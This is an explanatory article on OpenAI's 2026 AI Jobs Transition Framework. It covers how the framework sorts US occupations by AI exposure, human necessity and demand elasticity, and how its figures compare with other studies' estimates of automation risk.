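# OpenAI's AI Jobs Transition Framework: how it sorts US occupations by the effect AI may have on them

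## What OpenAI published and the ideas behind it

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published the AI Jobs Transition Framework in April 2026. The framework sorts US occupations by the effect that artificial intelligence (AI) may have on them in the near term. By the time it was published, several studies had compared what AI can do with what people do at work, and their results suggested large and immediate effects. Employment statistics did not clearly show such effects. The framework is meant to distinguish, among the jobs that AI could affect, those that might lose workers, those that might mainly change in content, and those that might gain workers.

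### The report and its four categories

Alex Martin Richmond, a labor economist at OpenAI, set out the method in a thirty-page report, *The AI jobs transition framework* (2026). Richmond has a doctorate from MIT and led research on labor market trends at the Burning Glass Institute before joining OpenAI in December 2025. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's first chief economist and a former economic official in the Biden administration, wrote the introductory note. In it, Chatterji warns against overstating the immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact.

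The news site Axios saw the report first and covered it on 16 April 2026 in *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom*. On 25 April, OpenAI published a web article for general readers, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026). Richmond adapted the method to Europe in June, in *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU* (2026).

The US report covers 921 occupations, which account for nearly all employment in the country. Richmond places each in one of four categories. The examples below come from OpenAI's web article.

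| Category | Share of US jobs | What may happen | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs at high automation risk | 18% | AI could do much of the work with far less human involvement | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders |
| Jobs that will reorganize | 24% | Key tasks still need people, but perhaps fewer of them | Lawyers, accountants, financial analysts |
| Jobs that grow with AI | 12% | Lower costs could raise demand enough to support more workers | Tutors, mental-health counselors, personal financial advisers |
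| Jobs with less immediate change | 46% | Large changes are less likely in the short term | Electricians, plumbers, roofers |

The percentages are shares of jobs, not of occupations, so an occupation with three million workers counts thirty times as much as one with a hundred thousand. Richmond describes the categories as a map of where pressure on the labor market may appear first, and writes that they "are not job-loss forecasts." The 18% is the share of jobs in occupations with a certain combination of traits, so the framework would not be refuted if most of the people in those jobs still had them in three years.

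The category names are more definite than the claims behind them. The names use "will" for jobs that reorganize and "grow" for jobs that increase, while Richmond writes in the descriptions that employment "may" decline or "could" grow. The European version softened two labels to "higher automation potential" and "jobs that may grow with AI".

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The framework is based on the idea that an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and that a new technology can take over some of them and leave the rest alone. Labor economists used this idea well before ChatGPT. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a paper on measuring AI's reach into occupations, describes how it led research on AI and work to move from judging whole jobs to judging single tasks.

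Richmond, like most researchers in this field, takes the list of tasks to judge from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. According to its official overview, the database has 923 occupations with full data and more than 19,000 task statements. The program updates it every quarter. Each occupation covers many job titles, so high school Spanish and physics teachers share the same list of tasks.

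For example, the database's entry for secondary school teachers, an occupation with about 1.1 million workers in 2024, contains 32 tasks. A language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which reads and writes text) can help with a fair number of them, such as preparing course outlines, setting lesson objectives, grading homework, and writing reports on students. The list also includes keeping order in the classroom, counseling students who have trouble adjusting, supervising field trips, and monitoring the cafeteria and bus loading.

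Suppose AI writes every lesson plan. Teachers gain some hours each week, but students still need an adult in the room. The effect on teaching jobs then depends on how the school uses those hours, not just on AI's ability to write the plans. The school could have teachers spend the time on students who have fallen behind, or it could give each teacher more classes and hire fewer teachers.

### What "exposure" means

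Economists call the overlap between what AI can do and what a worker does *exposure*. The word sounds like a danger, which has caused much confusion. *Who Counts as Exposed?* defines a task as exposed if a person with help from an AI system can do it much faster at comparable quality. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) uses a more demanding definition, the share of a task's substantive content that current AI systems could perform themselves. If a tool halves the time a teacher needs to grade essays, grading is exposed under the first definition. Under the second, it is exposed only to the extent that the tool does the grading. Both papers include the same warning that exposure is neither adoption nor an employment outcome.

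Richmond's version is *theoretical exposure*, the share of an occupation's task time that goes to tasks a language model could affect, either alone or with added software. An occupation whose workers spend 28 hours of a 40-hour week on such tasks has a theoretical exposure of 70%. This does not mean that AI can do 70% of the job, because a model can affect a task without being able to do all of it.

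The task judgments behind this measure come from a 2023 study by OpenAI researchers and outside colleagues. One of those colleagues, Daniel Rock of the Wharton School, spoke on an OpenAI panel the day before the framework's release. Rock said in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) that people often see exposure as negative, but "we made no claims that that was a negative thing at all." He said the scores showed only that tasks could change.

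### Why a job can survive the automation of its tasks

The simplest reason a job highly exposed to AI may still need a person is that someone has to be present or sign. Court reporters, who make the official record of what people say in court, rank among the five most exposed occupations on some measures. But Richmond notes that the law in most US jurisdictions still requires a human to certify each transcript. Although transcription may be most of the work, this requirement keeps court reporters employed, at least until the law changes.

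Workers also tend to fill the time AI frees up with other work. In National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*, the economist Michael Strain, who works with OpenAI, gives the example of a store manager. If AI takes over staff schedules and inventory, the manager has more time to coach workers and solve problems on the shop floor. Sometimes the AI itself creates the new work. Richmond said on the OpenAI panel that after Codex, the company's coding agent, analyzes data, Richmond has to check the analysis before passing it on to Chatterji, which was not a task before. This makes it hard to tell whether Codex has automated the analysis or only helped with it, a distinction Richmond called "really difficult" to measure.

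The framework also considers demand. If AI makes a service cheaper to provide and providers pass on the saving, customers may buy more of it. OpenAI gives the example of tutoring. Many families who would like a tutor cannot afford one, so a lower price could bring in enough new students to create work for more tutors, even though each tutor would handle more students than before.

None of this guarantees that the number of jobs will hold up. A legal system that requires human lawyers could still need fewer of them. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI lets each lawyer handle 25% more cases. If lower fees raise the number of cases by only 10%, the system needs 12% fewer lawyers (1.10 divided by 1.25 is 0.88). If the number of cases rises by 40% instead, it needs 12% more. The legal requirement and AI's abilities are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much demand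 grows when fees fall.

Employers also have reasons to move slowly, even where AI could do nearly all of the work. They have to redesign the workflow, connect the AI to older systems, deal with its errors, and find out whether it costs less than the people it would replace. These frictions delay the effect on jobs, but they are a weaker reason to expect a job to last than a licensing law is.

### The thesis that exposure is "too blunt"

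These considerations lead Richmond to the report's central claim, that exposure alone is "too blunt a measure" to predict which jobs will face disruption soon. A highly exposed occupation may still need people because of regulation, trust or physical work. Disruption may still reach a moderately exposed one if the exposed tasks are central to the job, people don't much mind whether a person does it, and lower prices bring in few new customers. Richmond thinks some administrative jobs fit this second description, and that a ranking by exposure alone would place them too low.

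The framework therefore combines theoretical exposure with two other measures. *Human necessity* records whether an occupation needs a person for physical, regulatory or relational reasons. Relational reasons apply to work such as teaching, where the value lies partly in the human connection. *Demand elasticity* measures how strongly customers respond to price, calculated as the percentage change in the quantity they buy divided by the percentage change in price. Richmond used OpenAI's language models to classify occupations by human necessity and estimate their demand elasticity from descriptions of the work.

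Richmond then compares the result with data on how people use ChatGPT for work. The report is not quite consistent about the role of these data. The introduction presents them as a check on a framework built from three measures. The appendix on methods describes four measures, with observed use helping to define "the scale of possible change". If the data helped produce the classification, they cannot also serve as independent evidence for it.

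Part of the thesis, that exposure does not amount to job loss, was already widely accepted, and Rock's remark suggests that the 2023 study never claimed otherwise. Research from outside OpenAI also supports it. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of what such scores capture and miss, describes work by Klein Teeselink and Carey on hundreds of millions of job postings from 39 countries. They separated automation that raises the expertise a job requires from automation that lowers it, and found that only the second kind predicts stagnant wages and job losses. Two occupations with the same exposure score can therefore fare differently. But the study distinguishes jobs by changes in expertise, which is not one of Richmond's three measures, so it does not show that human necessity and demand elasticity are the right way to address the limits of exposure scores.

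Richmond's one piece of evidence for the remedy is that theoretical exposure and estimated demand elasticity are barely correlated across occupations. This shows that the elasticity estimates add something the exposure measure lacks, but it doesn't show that the addition is accurate. The elasticities are a language model's estimates, and random numbers would also be uncorrelated with exposure.

Teachers show how much a job's category can depend on the added measures. OpenAI's web article lists them among the jobs likely to reorganize, while Axios lists them under less immediate change. Both could be right, since the government database splits teachers into several occupations, which may have landed in different categories. That explanation works less well for software developers, who are a single occupation in Richmond's charts. The web article lists them among the jobs likely to reorganize,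 and Axios lists them among those likely to grow in number. These examples are an unreliable guide for a reader looking up a particular job.

### How near is the "near term"?

Richmond writes of "near-term", "short-term" and "immediate" effects without dating them. The only stated time horizon is in the demand estimate, for which the language model estimated how much more of an occupation's output customers would want over the next two to three years if its price fell by 10%. Counted from the report's publication, that period ends between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

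The framework's other inputs come from different periods. The exposure judgments date from 2023, and the ChatGPT conversations from the second half of 2025. Human necessity reflects current laws and preferences, which Richmond expects may shift. No part of the framework projects what AI systems will be able to do in 2028. It comes closer to describing what could follow from AI roughly as researchers judged it in 2023, once customers have had a couple of years to respond to lower prices. If AI improves quickly, the categories could be out of date before 2028.

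Richmond makes no forecast for the longer run, but the report names some ways the picture could change. Progress in robotics could reduce the need for a person in physical work. The boundaries between occupations could shift. AI might also make some kinds of output so cheap and abundant that demand can't keep up, and then even occupations that now look likely to grow could shrink. Richmond considers this last possibility potentially critical and does not know how fast it might happen.

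The 46% of jobs with less immediate change are not permanently safe, as Richmond cautions. An apprentice electrician who starts work in 2026 may well retire in the 2060s, but the category covers perhaps the first three years of that career.

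## Measuring which tasks AI could do

The framework first sorts occupations by whether AI could do or speed up much of the work. Occupations where it could not are grouped as jobs with less immediate change. This step relies on the task ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 study by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, including Daniel Rock. In the title, GPT stands for both generative pre-trained transformer, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and general-purpose technology, the economists' term for inventions like the steam engine that spread through a whole economy.

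### How the 2023 study rated tasks

The researchers took 19,265 tasks from O\*NET and asked the same thing about each. Could a worker of average skill, with access to a language model, finish the task in half the time or less at the same quality? Quality counted as the same if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Each task got one of these labels:

- **E0, no exposure.** The model saves less than half the time or makes the result worse. Repairing a product after an inspection is E0, because it takes hands.
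- **E1, direct exposure.** The model alone, in a chat window like ChatGPT's, halves the time. Translating a text is E1, and so is summarizing a document of medium length.
- **E2, exposure with added software.** The model alone is not enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would halve the time. One example was a tool into which teachers load a grading rubric and their students' essays, and which returns the grades.

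A separate label covered tasks that need image capabilities, and the researchers merged it with E2 in their analysis.

The raters had to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words at a time and had no information about the past year except what someone gave it. The researchers admit that the threshold, halving the time a task takes, was somewhat arbitrary. They set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. A task that a tool shortens from sixty minutes to forty therefore doesn't count as exposed, even if millions of people do it every day.

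A task could also count as exposed even if a person still had to make the decision. One example in the instructions was an allergist prescribing medication. This task was E2 because a model could suggest a diagnosis and draft the prescription, though the doctor had to approve it.

Both people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, applied the labels. The human raters were the researchers and annotators who had earlier reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew the models well but not the jobs. They mostly rated general work activities without seeing which occupation each belonged to, though some activities cover very different work. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applies to casino cashiers who cash checks in person and to online merchants who email order confirmations. GPT-4 rated every task together with its occupation. The researchers had adjusted its instructions to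 bring its answers closer to a sample of human labels, so its agreement with people is not fully independent evidence.

### Three scores from the same labels

Eloundou and colleagues turned the labels into three scores. In the formulas below, E1 and E2 are the shares of tasks with those labels.

| Score | Formula | Average over all tasks, human raters | Average over all tasks, GPT-4 | How often the two agreed |
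|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (alpha) | E1 | 15% | 14% | 81% |
| β (beta) | E1 + 0.5 × E2 | 31% | 35% | 66% |
| ζ (zeta) | E1 + E2 | 47% | 56% | 82% |

The researchers preferred β, which counts E2 tasks at half weight because someone still has to invest in the software. They described α as a lower bound and ζ as an upper bound.

People and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of tasks for α, but both labeled about 85% of tasks as not directly exposed, and random labels in those proportions would match about 75% of the time. For ζ, they agreed on 82% of tasks, while random labels would match only about half the time. The raters could tell which tasks AI might affect in some way, but they often disagreed about which ones it could already speed up without extra software.

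OpenAI's theoretical exposure measure counts both E1 and E2 tasks in full, so it corresponds to ζ, the upper bound. By the test above, ζ is the most reliable of the three scores, but it also gives the highest estimates of exposure. Richmond does not state whether the framework uses the human or the GPT-4 ratings. The choice matters at the top of the scale, where every task was rated as exposed in 86 occupations by GPT-4 and in 15 by the human raters.

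### From task ratings to a share of working time

Richmond then weights each task by its estimated share of the occupation's working time. A hypothetical office assistant with a 40-hour week shows how this works.

| Task | Hours per week | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Write and edit letters and emails | 6 | E1 |
| Find answers in company records | 10 | E2 |
| Summarize long contracts | 12 | E2 |
| Receive visitors | 5 | E0 |
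| Sort and deliver mail | 7 | E0 |

The exposed tasks take 28 of the job's 40 hours (6 + 10 + 12), so its theoretical exposure is 70%. The score would be 42.5% if E2 tasks got half credit, and 15% if only direct exposure counted. Counting tasks instead of hours would give 60%, since three of the five are exposed.

A task passes the test if AI could at least halve the time it takes. If every rating is right and the software exists, a score of 70% therefore means that the assistant saves at least 14 hours, or 35% of the week. The saving could be larger, but the score doesn't measure how much larger.

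The time weights are the weakest part of this step. Richmond calls them estimates but doesn't explain how OpenAI made them, and promises further details in a technical appendix. Other researchers have derived time shares from O\*NET's surveys of how often workers do each task, or had a language model estimate them. The weights may not matter much on average. Eloundou and colleagues found that weighting tasks by importance barely changed their results, although ignoring importance gave barbers a surprisingly high score.

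Average theoretical exposure is 90% for jobs at high automation risk, 72% for jobs that grow with AI, and 67% for jobs that will reorganize. Richmond puts it at 27% for jobs with less immediate change, or about 11 hours of a 40-hour week.

### What three years have done to the ratings

The ratings assume a model that reads a few pages at a time, but by late 2026, AI models can finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), a paper on standards for such scores, calls them "frontier-dependent measurements whose validity decays rapidly." In *AI Exposure Scores*, researchers at the AI company Cohere put the progress since GPT-4 at 26% on an index of model performance, but a point on the index does not correspond to any number of tasks, so the figure is hard to use here.

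The age of the ratings affects OpenAI's version less than it might seem, because that version counts E2 tasks in full. E1 and E2 tasks already contribute all of their hours, so a better model could raise only the contribution of E0 tasks, many of which are physical. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had language models judge which O\*NET tasks need a body, and the models selected 44% of them. GPT-4 labeled the same share of tasks E0 in 2023. The two groups of tasks are not identical, but the match suggests that the old ratings left limited room for growth in office work.

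Usage data also suggest that the raters missed little of what people now ask chatbots to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that the 2023 study had rated 97% of the tasks observed in Claude use as exposed. This is a weak test of newer abilities, though, because people mostly bring a chatbot work they already know it can handle.

The ratings look most out of date for work that involves neither much text nor much physical effort. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink scored how feasible it would be to train AI on each task by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices a task and receives a reward for success. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score high on this index but low on the 2023 index. Their monitoring and control work involves few documents, but it has clear outcomes and a computer can simulate it. Musicians and chief executives score low on the reinforcement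 learning index but high on the 2023 index.

If newer ratings moved tasks like these out of E0, some occupations would leave the category of jobs with less immediate change. The age of the ratings therefore probably makes the 46% too high and the combined share of the other three categories too low. The shift might be spread over many occupations. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations of AI's work on text-based tasks from people who do such work, and found little evidence that AI's abilities surge on small sets of tasks.

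The shares would not reflect some of the progress since 2023. If AI could halve the time a task took in 2023 and can finish it alone in 2026, the task counts the same in both years. The framework could therefore miss a large change in the jobs it already rates as highly exposed.

### Why re-rating the tasks is not a simple fix

If OpenAI had used a newer model to rate the tasks again, a change in average exposure could have reflected the choice of model more than any progress in AI. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) tested the 2023 instructions on three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model, and some pairs of models agreed on only 57% of tasks. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, one model rated 3% of occupations as high risk and another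 51%. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked them much lower.

Ratings are not always this unstable. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also used three models, and their scores for occupations correlated at about 0.97 with those of the main rater. Their instructions were more detailed, with a yes-or-no test for physical work followed by eight separate scores. This agreement doesn't show that the scores are correct, and some of it comes from the first test, because every task that fails it gets a zero.

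*Who Counts as Exposed?* contains the most detailed re-rating. Three MIT researchers had seven open models label all of O\*NET's tasks under a rubric updated for 2026, which now covers a hypothetical AI system that can browse the web and use ordinary office software. The researchers ran the models with and without background material, which consisted of news and research passages, facts about the workplace, and an instruction to identify the most time-consuming part of the task. They also produced versions of the ratings with and without an adjustment to match observed Claude use.

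The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations with exposure above 50%. Both 2026 columns use the background material.

| Credit for E2 tasks | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings | 2026 ratings adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full, as in OpenAI's framework | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The exposed share of workers depends far more on how much credit E2 tasks get than on when the tasks were rated. With the 2023 ratings alone, the share is about 4% with no credit, 28% with half credit and 57% with full credit. No experiment can settle which credit is right, because the question is how much a time saving should count when someone still has to build or install the software it requires.

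The newer ratings show more exposure in some respects and less in others. Six of the seven models rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 did in 2023, but they applied the labels for added software and image capabilities to 12% to 24% of tasks, compared with 41% in the old ratings. In the version adjusted to Claude use, with half credit for E2, exposure fell from 96% to 21% for court reporters and rose from 53% to 86% for paralegals. Much of the caution in the newer ratings comes from the background material. Without that material or the adjustment, and with half credit for E2, the number of exposed workers was 69 million instead of 39 million.

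This is evidence against the view that the 46% is too high. If the cautious models are right, OpenAI's full credit for E2 puts too many jobs in the three more affected categories, and the 46% is too low. But the researchers used fairly small models, and much of the software that raters had to imagine in 2023 is now common, such as chatbots that search the web, read long documents and accept images. Full credit is easier to defend in 2026 than it was when Eloundou and colleagues called it an upper bound, so the 46% still seems more likely to be too high than too low, though it is unclear by how much.

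### How other indexes rank jobs

The differences grow when researchers use something other than task ratings. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) compares six earlier indexes with its own. An index based on the wording of AI patents ranks wastewater treatment operators first. One based on a survey about human abilities ranks genetic counselors first, and one that scores work activities for their suitability for machine learning ranks morticians second. Most of the older indexes are barely correlated with each other or with the newer ones.

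The indexes also differ on which workers are exposed. In the oldest, from 2017, exposure falls steeply as pay rises, while in the four most recent, better-paid jobs are more exposed. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief, describes the same shift from routine work to "brain work." Part of the shift reflects real change in the technology, since the older indexes came before chatbots that write.

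Indexes that rank jobs similarly can still differ in how much exposure they report. Steele and Cruz built an index from Claude and ChatGPT queries that has a 0.89 correlation with Anthropic's usage-based index, but average exposure is 24% in theirs and 8% in Anthropic's. Steele and Cruz assumed that AI could handle 80% of the tasks people bring to Claude most often and 5% of those they never bring, whereas Anthropic counts unobserved tasks as zero. Such assumptions can leave a ranking largely unchanged, but they directly affect the share of jobs above a cutoff, which is what OpenAI reports.

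One response is to combine several indexes. *AI Exposure Scores* describes a 2025 study by Frank and colleagues, who found that no single index predicted an occupation's unemployment risk well. A weighted combination did much better, explaining about 30% of the variation. OpenAI's framework uses a single index to estimate what AI can do.

### The 18% and earlier headline figures

The most famous older estimate to compare with OpenAI's 18% is 47%, which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne first published in 2013. Steele and Cruz explain that Frey and Osborne labeled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They then used a statistical model to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations from nine traits that are hard to automate, such as negotiation, originality and finger dexterity. The 47% is the share of US jobs in occupations with a probability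 above 70%, over perhaps a decade or two.

In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk of automation, in a working paper for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. They still defined high risk as a chance of automation above 70%, but they used a survey in which workers described their own tasks. People with the same job title often do different work, and many whose titles suggested they could be replaced spent time on tasks that were hard to automate.

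| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | Frey and Osborne | US jobs in occupations with an estimated automation probability above 70% |
| 9% | Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn | Jobs in 21 OECD countries above the same threshold, judged from individual workers' tasks |
| 80% | Eloundou and colleagues | US workers in occupations with a β score of at least 10% |
| 19% | Eloundou and colleagues | US workers in occupations with a β score of at least 50% |
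| 18% | Richmond | US jobs in occupations with high exposure, a weak need for a person, and too little expected growth in demand |

The 18% and the 19% are close only by coincidence. Under β, an occupation made up entirely of E2 tasks would just reach 50%, so the 19% leaves out many jobs that OpenAI's method treats as highly exposed. The summary of the 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in the journal *Science*, gave figures without the half credit. About 1.8% of jobs had more than half their tasks affected by language models alone, and just over 46% did when additional software was included. That 46% means nearly the opposite of OpenAI's 46%, which is the share of jobs with less immediate change. The 2023 paper also reported that AI could speed up 47% to 56% of all tasks, a figure unrelated to Frey and Osborne's 47% of jobs.

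The three categories that require high exposure add up to 54% of US jobs. Richmond narrows this to 18% by applying the measures of human necessity and demand, so the lower figure is not evidence that OpenAI thinks AI can do less than Frey and Osborne expected.

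## Deciding where a person is still required

Human necessity, the framework's second measure, records whether a person has to stay at the center of a job, however exposed the job is to AI. Necessity doesn't always fall as exposure rises, although Richmond describes the two as opposite sides of a coin. For example, training users and meeting with management count as less exposed tasks for software developers, but AI can now do both in some formats, so their low exposure doesn't mean that the job requires a person. In law, exposure is high, but regulation still bars AI from many parts of the work.

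Most exposure indexes have no such measure. Steele and Cruz note that recent indexes make no assumptions about the stakes of a task, and that it is still unclear how firmly society will insist on human oversight of very high-stakes decisions.

### Physical, regulatory and relational necessity

Richmond recognizes three reasons why an occupation may need a person:

- Physical necessity applies when the job takes physical action in the real world, such as in-person care or field inspection.
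- Regulatory and accountability necessity applies when decisions need a license holder's approval, or when someone must answer for the outcome.
- Relational necessity applies when much of a service's worth comes from trust in the person who provides it or a bond with them, as in teaching, caring for or persuading people.

Many occupations need a person for more than one reason, but the framework gives each a single label. Physical necessity takes priority, followed by regulatory and then relational necessity. In the European version, Richmond labels midwives physical, although they also have professional responsibilities and close relationships with patients. The label is therefore a poor guide to how long an occupation will need a person. If a robot could one day do a midwife's physical work, the other two reasons would remain, whereas stocking shelves may require a person only for the physical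 work.

The table applies the test to five occupations.

| Occupation | What AI can do | What may still call for a person | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | Transcribe speech | A legal duty to certify the transcript | Regulatory, by Richmond's reasoning |
| Nurses | Help with records and summarize information | Bedside care and responsibility for patients' safety | Physical in the European version, relational in a US list of examples |
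| Teachers | Write lesson plans and grade assignments | Live instruction, classroom management and trust | Relational |
| Lawyers | Draft contracts and summarize evidence | Accountability and representation | Regulatory |
| Customer service representatives | Almost all of the tasks, if the job is virtual | Many customers' preference for talking to a person | None |

The labels for nurses and teachers are hard to reconcile with the stated order of priority. In the US report, Richmond writes that physical care and accountability are central to nursing, which should give nurses the physical label, but the next page uses them as an example of relational necessity. Both versions label teachers relational, even though Richmond stresses that they must be physically present in the classroom. Perhaps being in the room is not the kind of physical action the definition covers. The inconsistency probably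 doesn't affect how the framework sorts these jobs, since any of the three labels appears to count as a strong need for a person.

### Why customers' preferences don't count

Richmond uses what the report calls a strict version of human necessity, which leaves out a general preference for dealing with people. According to the appendix, the aim is to find "hard human bottlenecks", cases where an employer would struggle to remove the worker even if AI could do more of the thinking. A preference is a weaker obstacle because an employer can override it, as when a phone company replaces its agents with a chatbot and accepts some complaints. A hospital can't replace its licensed nurses that way.

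The line is hard to draw, however, because Richmond also describes relational necessity as largely based on what people prefer today. The distinction seems to depend on whether human contact is part of what the customer is paying for, as it may be when a student's family hires a tutor. Most people who call about a bill just want it corrected, but someone closing a dead parent's account may care a great deal about who answers. Persuasion also counts as relational, and it is a large part of many sales jobs.

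OpenAI's web article departs from the strict version. Its first reason why people may remain essential is that "customers want human interaction".

Excluding preferences matters most for jobs like customer service, where Richmond thinks AI may already be able to do nearly everything. In the European version, customer service representatives have no necessity label and face "greater automation pressure". Necessity only separates jobs at high automation risk from jobs that will reorganize, so counting preferences could only move jobs from the first category to the second. The strict definition therefore puts a larger share of jobs at high automation risk (18%) and a smaller share in the reorganizing category (24%) than a broader one would. Richmond does not report how large the difference is.

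The strict version is better for an early-warning tool. Many customers may care less about dealing with a person once the automated service is cheaper or faster, and employers can find out by trying it. But the 18% then includes some jobs that may last for years because customers are used to dealing with a person.

### How OpenAI assigned the labels

Richmond describes the labeling in two ways. The main text says OpenAI asked GPT-5.4, one of its language models, to categorize each occupation. The appendix describes "structured rules" for occupational titles and descriptions, and does not mention a model. Both accounts can be true if the rules were part of the model's instructions. But structured rules could also mean a list of keywords for a simple program to look up, which would produce different errors. With either method, a title and a short description may not show every license or duty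 the law requires for a job.

The report doesn't include the prompt, the rules, an error rate, or a comparison with human judgments. Richmond promised further details and robustness checks in a technical appendix, but OpenAI does not appear to have released one by early December 2026. Outside researchers therefore can't repeat the labeling or check how many occupations would change category under slightly different instructions.

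Yin and colleagues show the risk of relying on one model's labels. When they estimated AI's effect on the labor market using different models' ratings of exposure, the county-level effect was negative and statistically significant with some ratings, and positive but insignificant with others. They didn't test ratings of necessity, which may be easier to judge in many cases, since any model can tell that a plumber has to be on site. Errors are more likely in office jobs with some responsibility but no license, and these jobs are often exposed enough for the necessity label to determine their category.

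### Liability as a limit on automation

Richmond's measure classifies each occupation as either needing a person or not, while Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, treat that need as a matter of degree. They divided occupations into 2,087 work activities from O\*NET, such as examining a crime scene for evidence. Four open language models scored each activity for technical feasibility, from 0 to 3, and for the harm a failure could cause, from 1 to 5. Typos in a document score 1, a lawsuit scores 4, and a danger to human life scores 5.

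Gao and Huang then converted the two scores into an automation index.

| Technical feasibility | Risk 1 or 2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (a language model can do it alone) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 (needs tools such as web search) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 (needs custom links to other systems) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (needs a person) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At risk level 4, an activity's index is at most 0.3, even if AI is fully capable of doing it, because a person still has to review the work and take responsibility for it. Each task takes the lowest index among its activities, so a single dangerous step rules out automating the whole task. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' indexes, weighted by importance.

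Only 41 of 923 occupations, or 4.4%, scored 0.6 or more. Data scientists scored highest at 0.71, followed by editors at 0.70. Just over half of the occupations scored below 0.3, and oral surgeons scored zero. The 4.4% is the share of occupations above a cutoff the researchers chose, so it isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 18% of jobs.

Gao and Huang also chose the caps in the table and call them heuristic. When they tried looser and stricter rules for risky work, the scores rose and fell, but the ranking of occupations hardly changed, with correlations above 0.98. The study is therefore better evidence of how occupations rank in protection than of how many are protected.

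It also can't show how much of that protection comes from liability. The models were instructed to give a technical score of 0 to work that involves complex physical interaction, nuanced emotional support, or critical moral and legal decisions. These categories closely resemble Richmond's three kinds of necessity, so the technical score already includes much of what the risk score was supposed to add.

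To check the models' ratings, Gao and Huang had 31 experts rate 100 of the activities. The two sets of ratings were close on technical feasibility, with a correlation above 0.8, but on risk the correlation was only 0.53 for the experts in law, ethics and management. On the activities where the models' ratings differed most from one another, these experts rated the risk at 2.86 on average, compared with the models' 2.51. Where the models' ratings were similar, the experts' were slightly lower. Gao and Huang attribute the higher ratings to caution among people who would bear the consequences. The panel was small and the models were not OpenAI's, but the result suggests that language models are less reliable at judging responsibility than at judging what AI can do. GPT-5.4 had to judge responsibility for every occupation in OpenAI's framework.

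### How many people a sign-off requires

A job can require a person and still employ fewer people, as Richmond notes about lawyers.

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, puts this into a model. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides work into execution, which produces a first version of something, and evaluation, which judges whether it is right. AI can take over more and more of the execution. Gan assumes that a fixed fraction of the evaluation always stays with people, because they can't fully delegate certification, liability and judgment. The human labor needed for a given amount of output is then

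H = e × s + (1 − e) × r

where e is the share of execution in the occupation, s is the human labor each unit of execution still takes, and r is the fraction of evaluation that stays human. In Gan's example, r is 0.5 and s starts at 1. An occupation with 60% execution needs 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 units of labor. If AI reduces s by 10%, the total falls by 0.06, or 7.5%. In an occupation with 40% execution, it falls by 5.7%. Neither occupation can do without people, but both need fewer hours of their work.

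The model holds output fixed and uses the same r for every occupation, although Gan acknowledges that licensing and liability differ between them. Richmond's measure captures some of those differences, but not how much human work each requirement preserves.

If AI increases output, a requirement for human review can also create work. Gan reports that reviewed submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine learning conference, rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026. The organizers kept reviews at about four per paper, partly by requiring each submission from 2025 on to have an author registered to review. Reviewers wrote nearly 76,000 reviews in 2026, up from under 5,000 in 2019, though the average review was shorter than in 2022. This is a single case, and Gan does not claim that AI caused the growth.

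Gan also had a language model score all 19,265 O\*NET tasks for how much execution they involve, and published the instructions given to the model. Four people independently rated a random sample of 200 tasks. The model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of the four ratings, while the raters' scores correlated with each other at only 0.52 on average. OpenAI could run a similar check on its necessity labels at little cost.

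The employment data don't yet show AI sorting workers as the model predicts. White-collar occupations that involve more execution have grown more slowly since 2012, long before ChatGPT, and Gan finds no clear change in this pattern after 2022. Most of the pattern also disappears among occupations in the same broad group, such as office support or healthcare.

### When the requirement changes

Robotics, changing preferences, and changes in the law could all reduce the need for a person. Even legal requirements, which may seem more durable, can be relaxed quickly, as happened with court reporters in California.

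California generally allows only certified shorthand reporters to take down the official word-for-word record of court proceedings, with exceptions for some lesser cases, according to the state Senate Judiciary Committee. The state has too few reporters. Its court system counted more than 2 million family, probate and larger civil hearings without such a record in the two years to March 2025. Hundreds of thousands of these took place in rooms with approved recording equipment that the law did not allow the courts to use.

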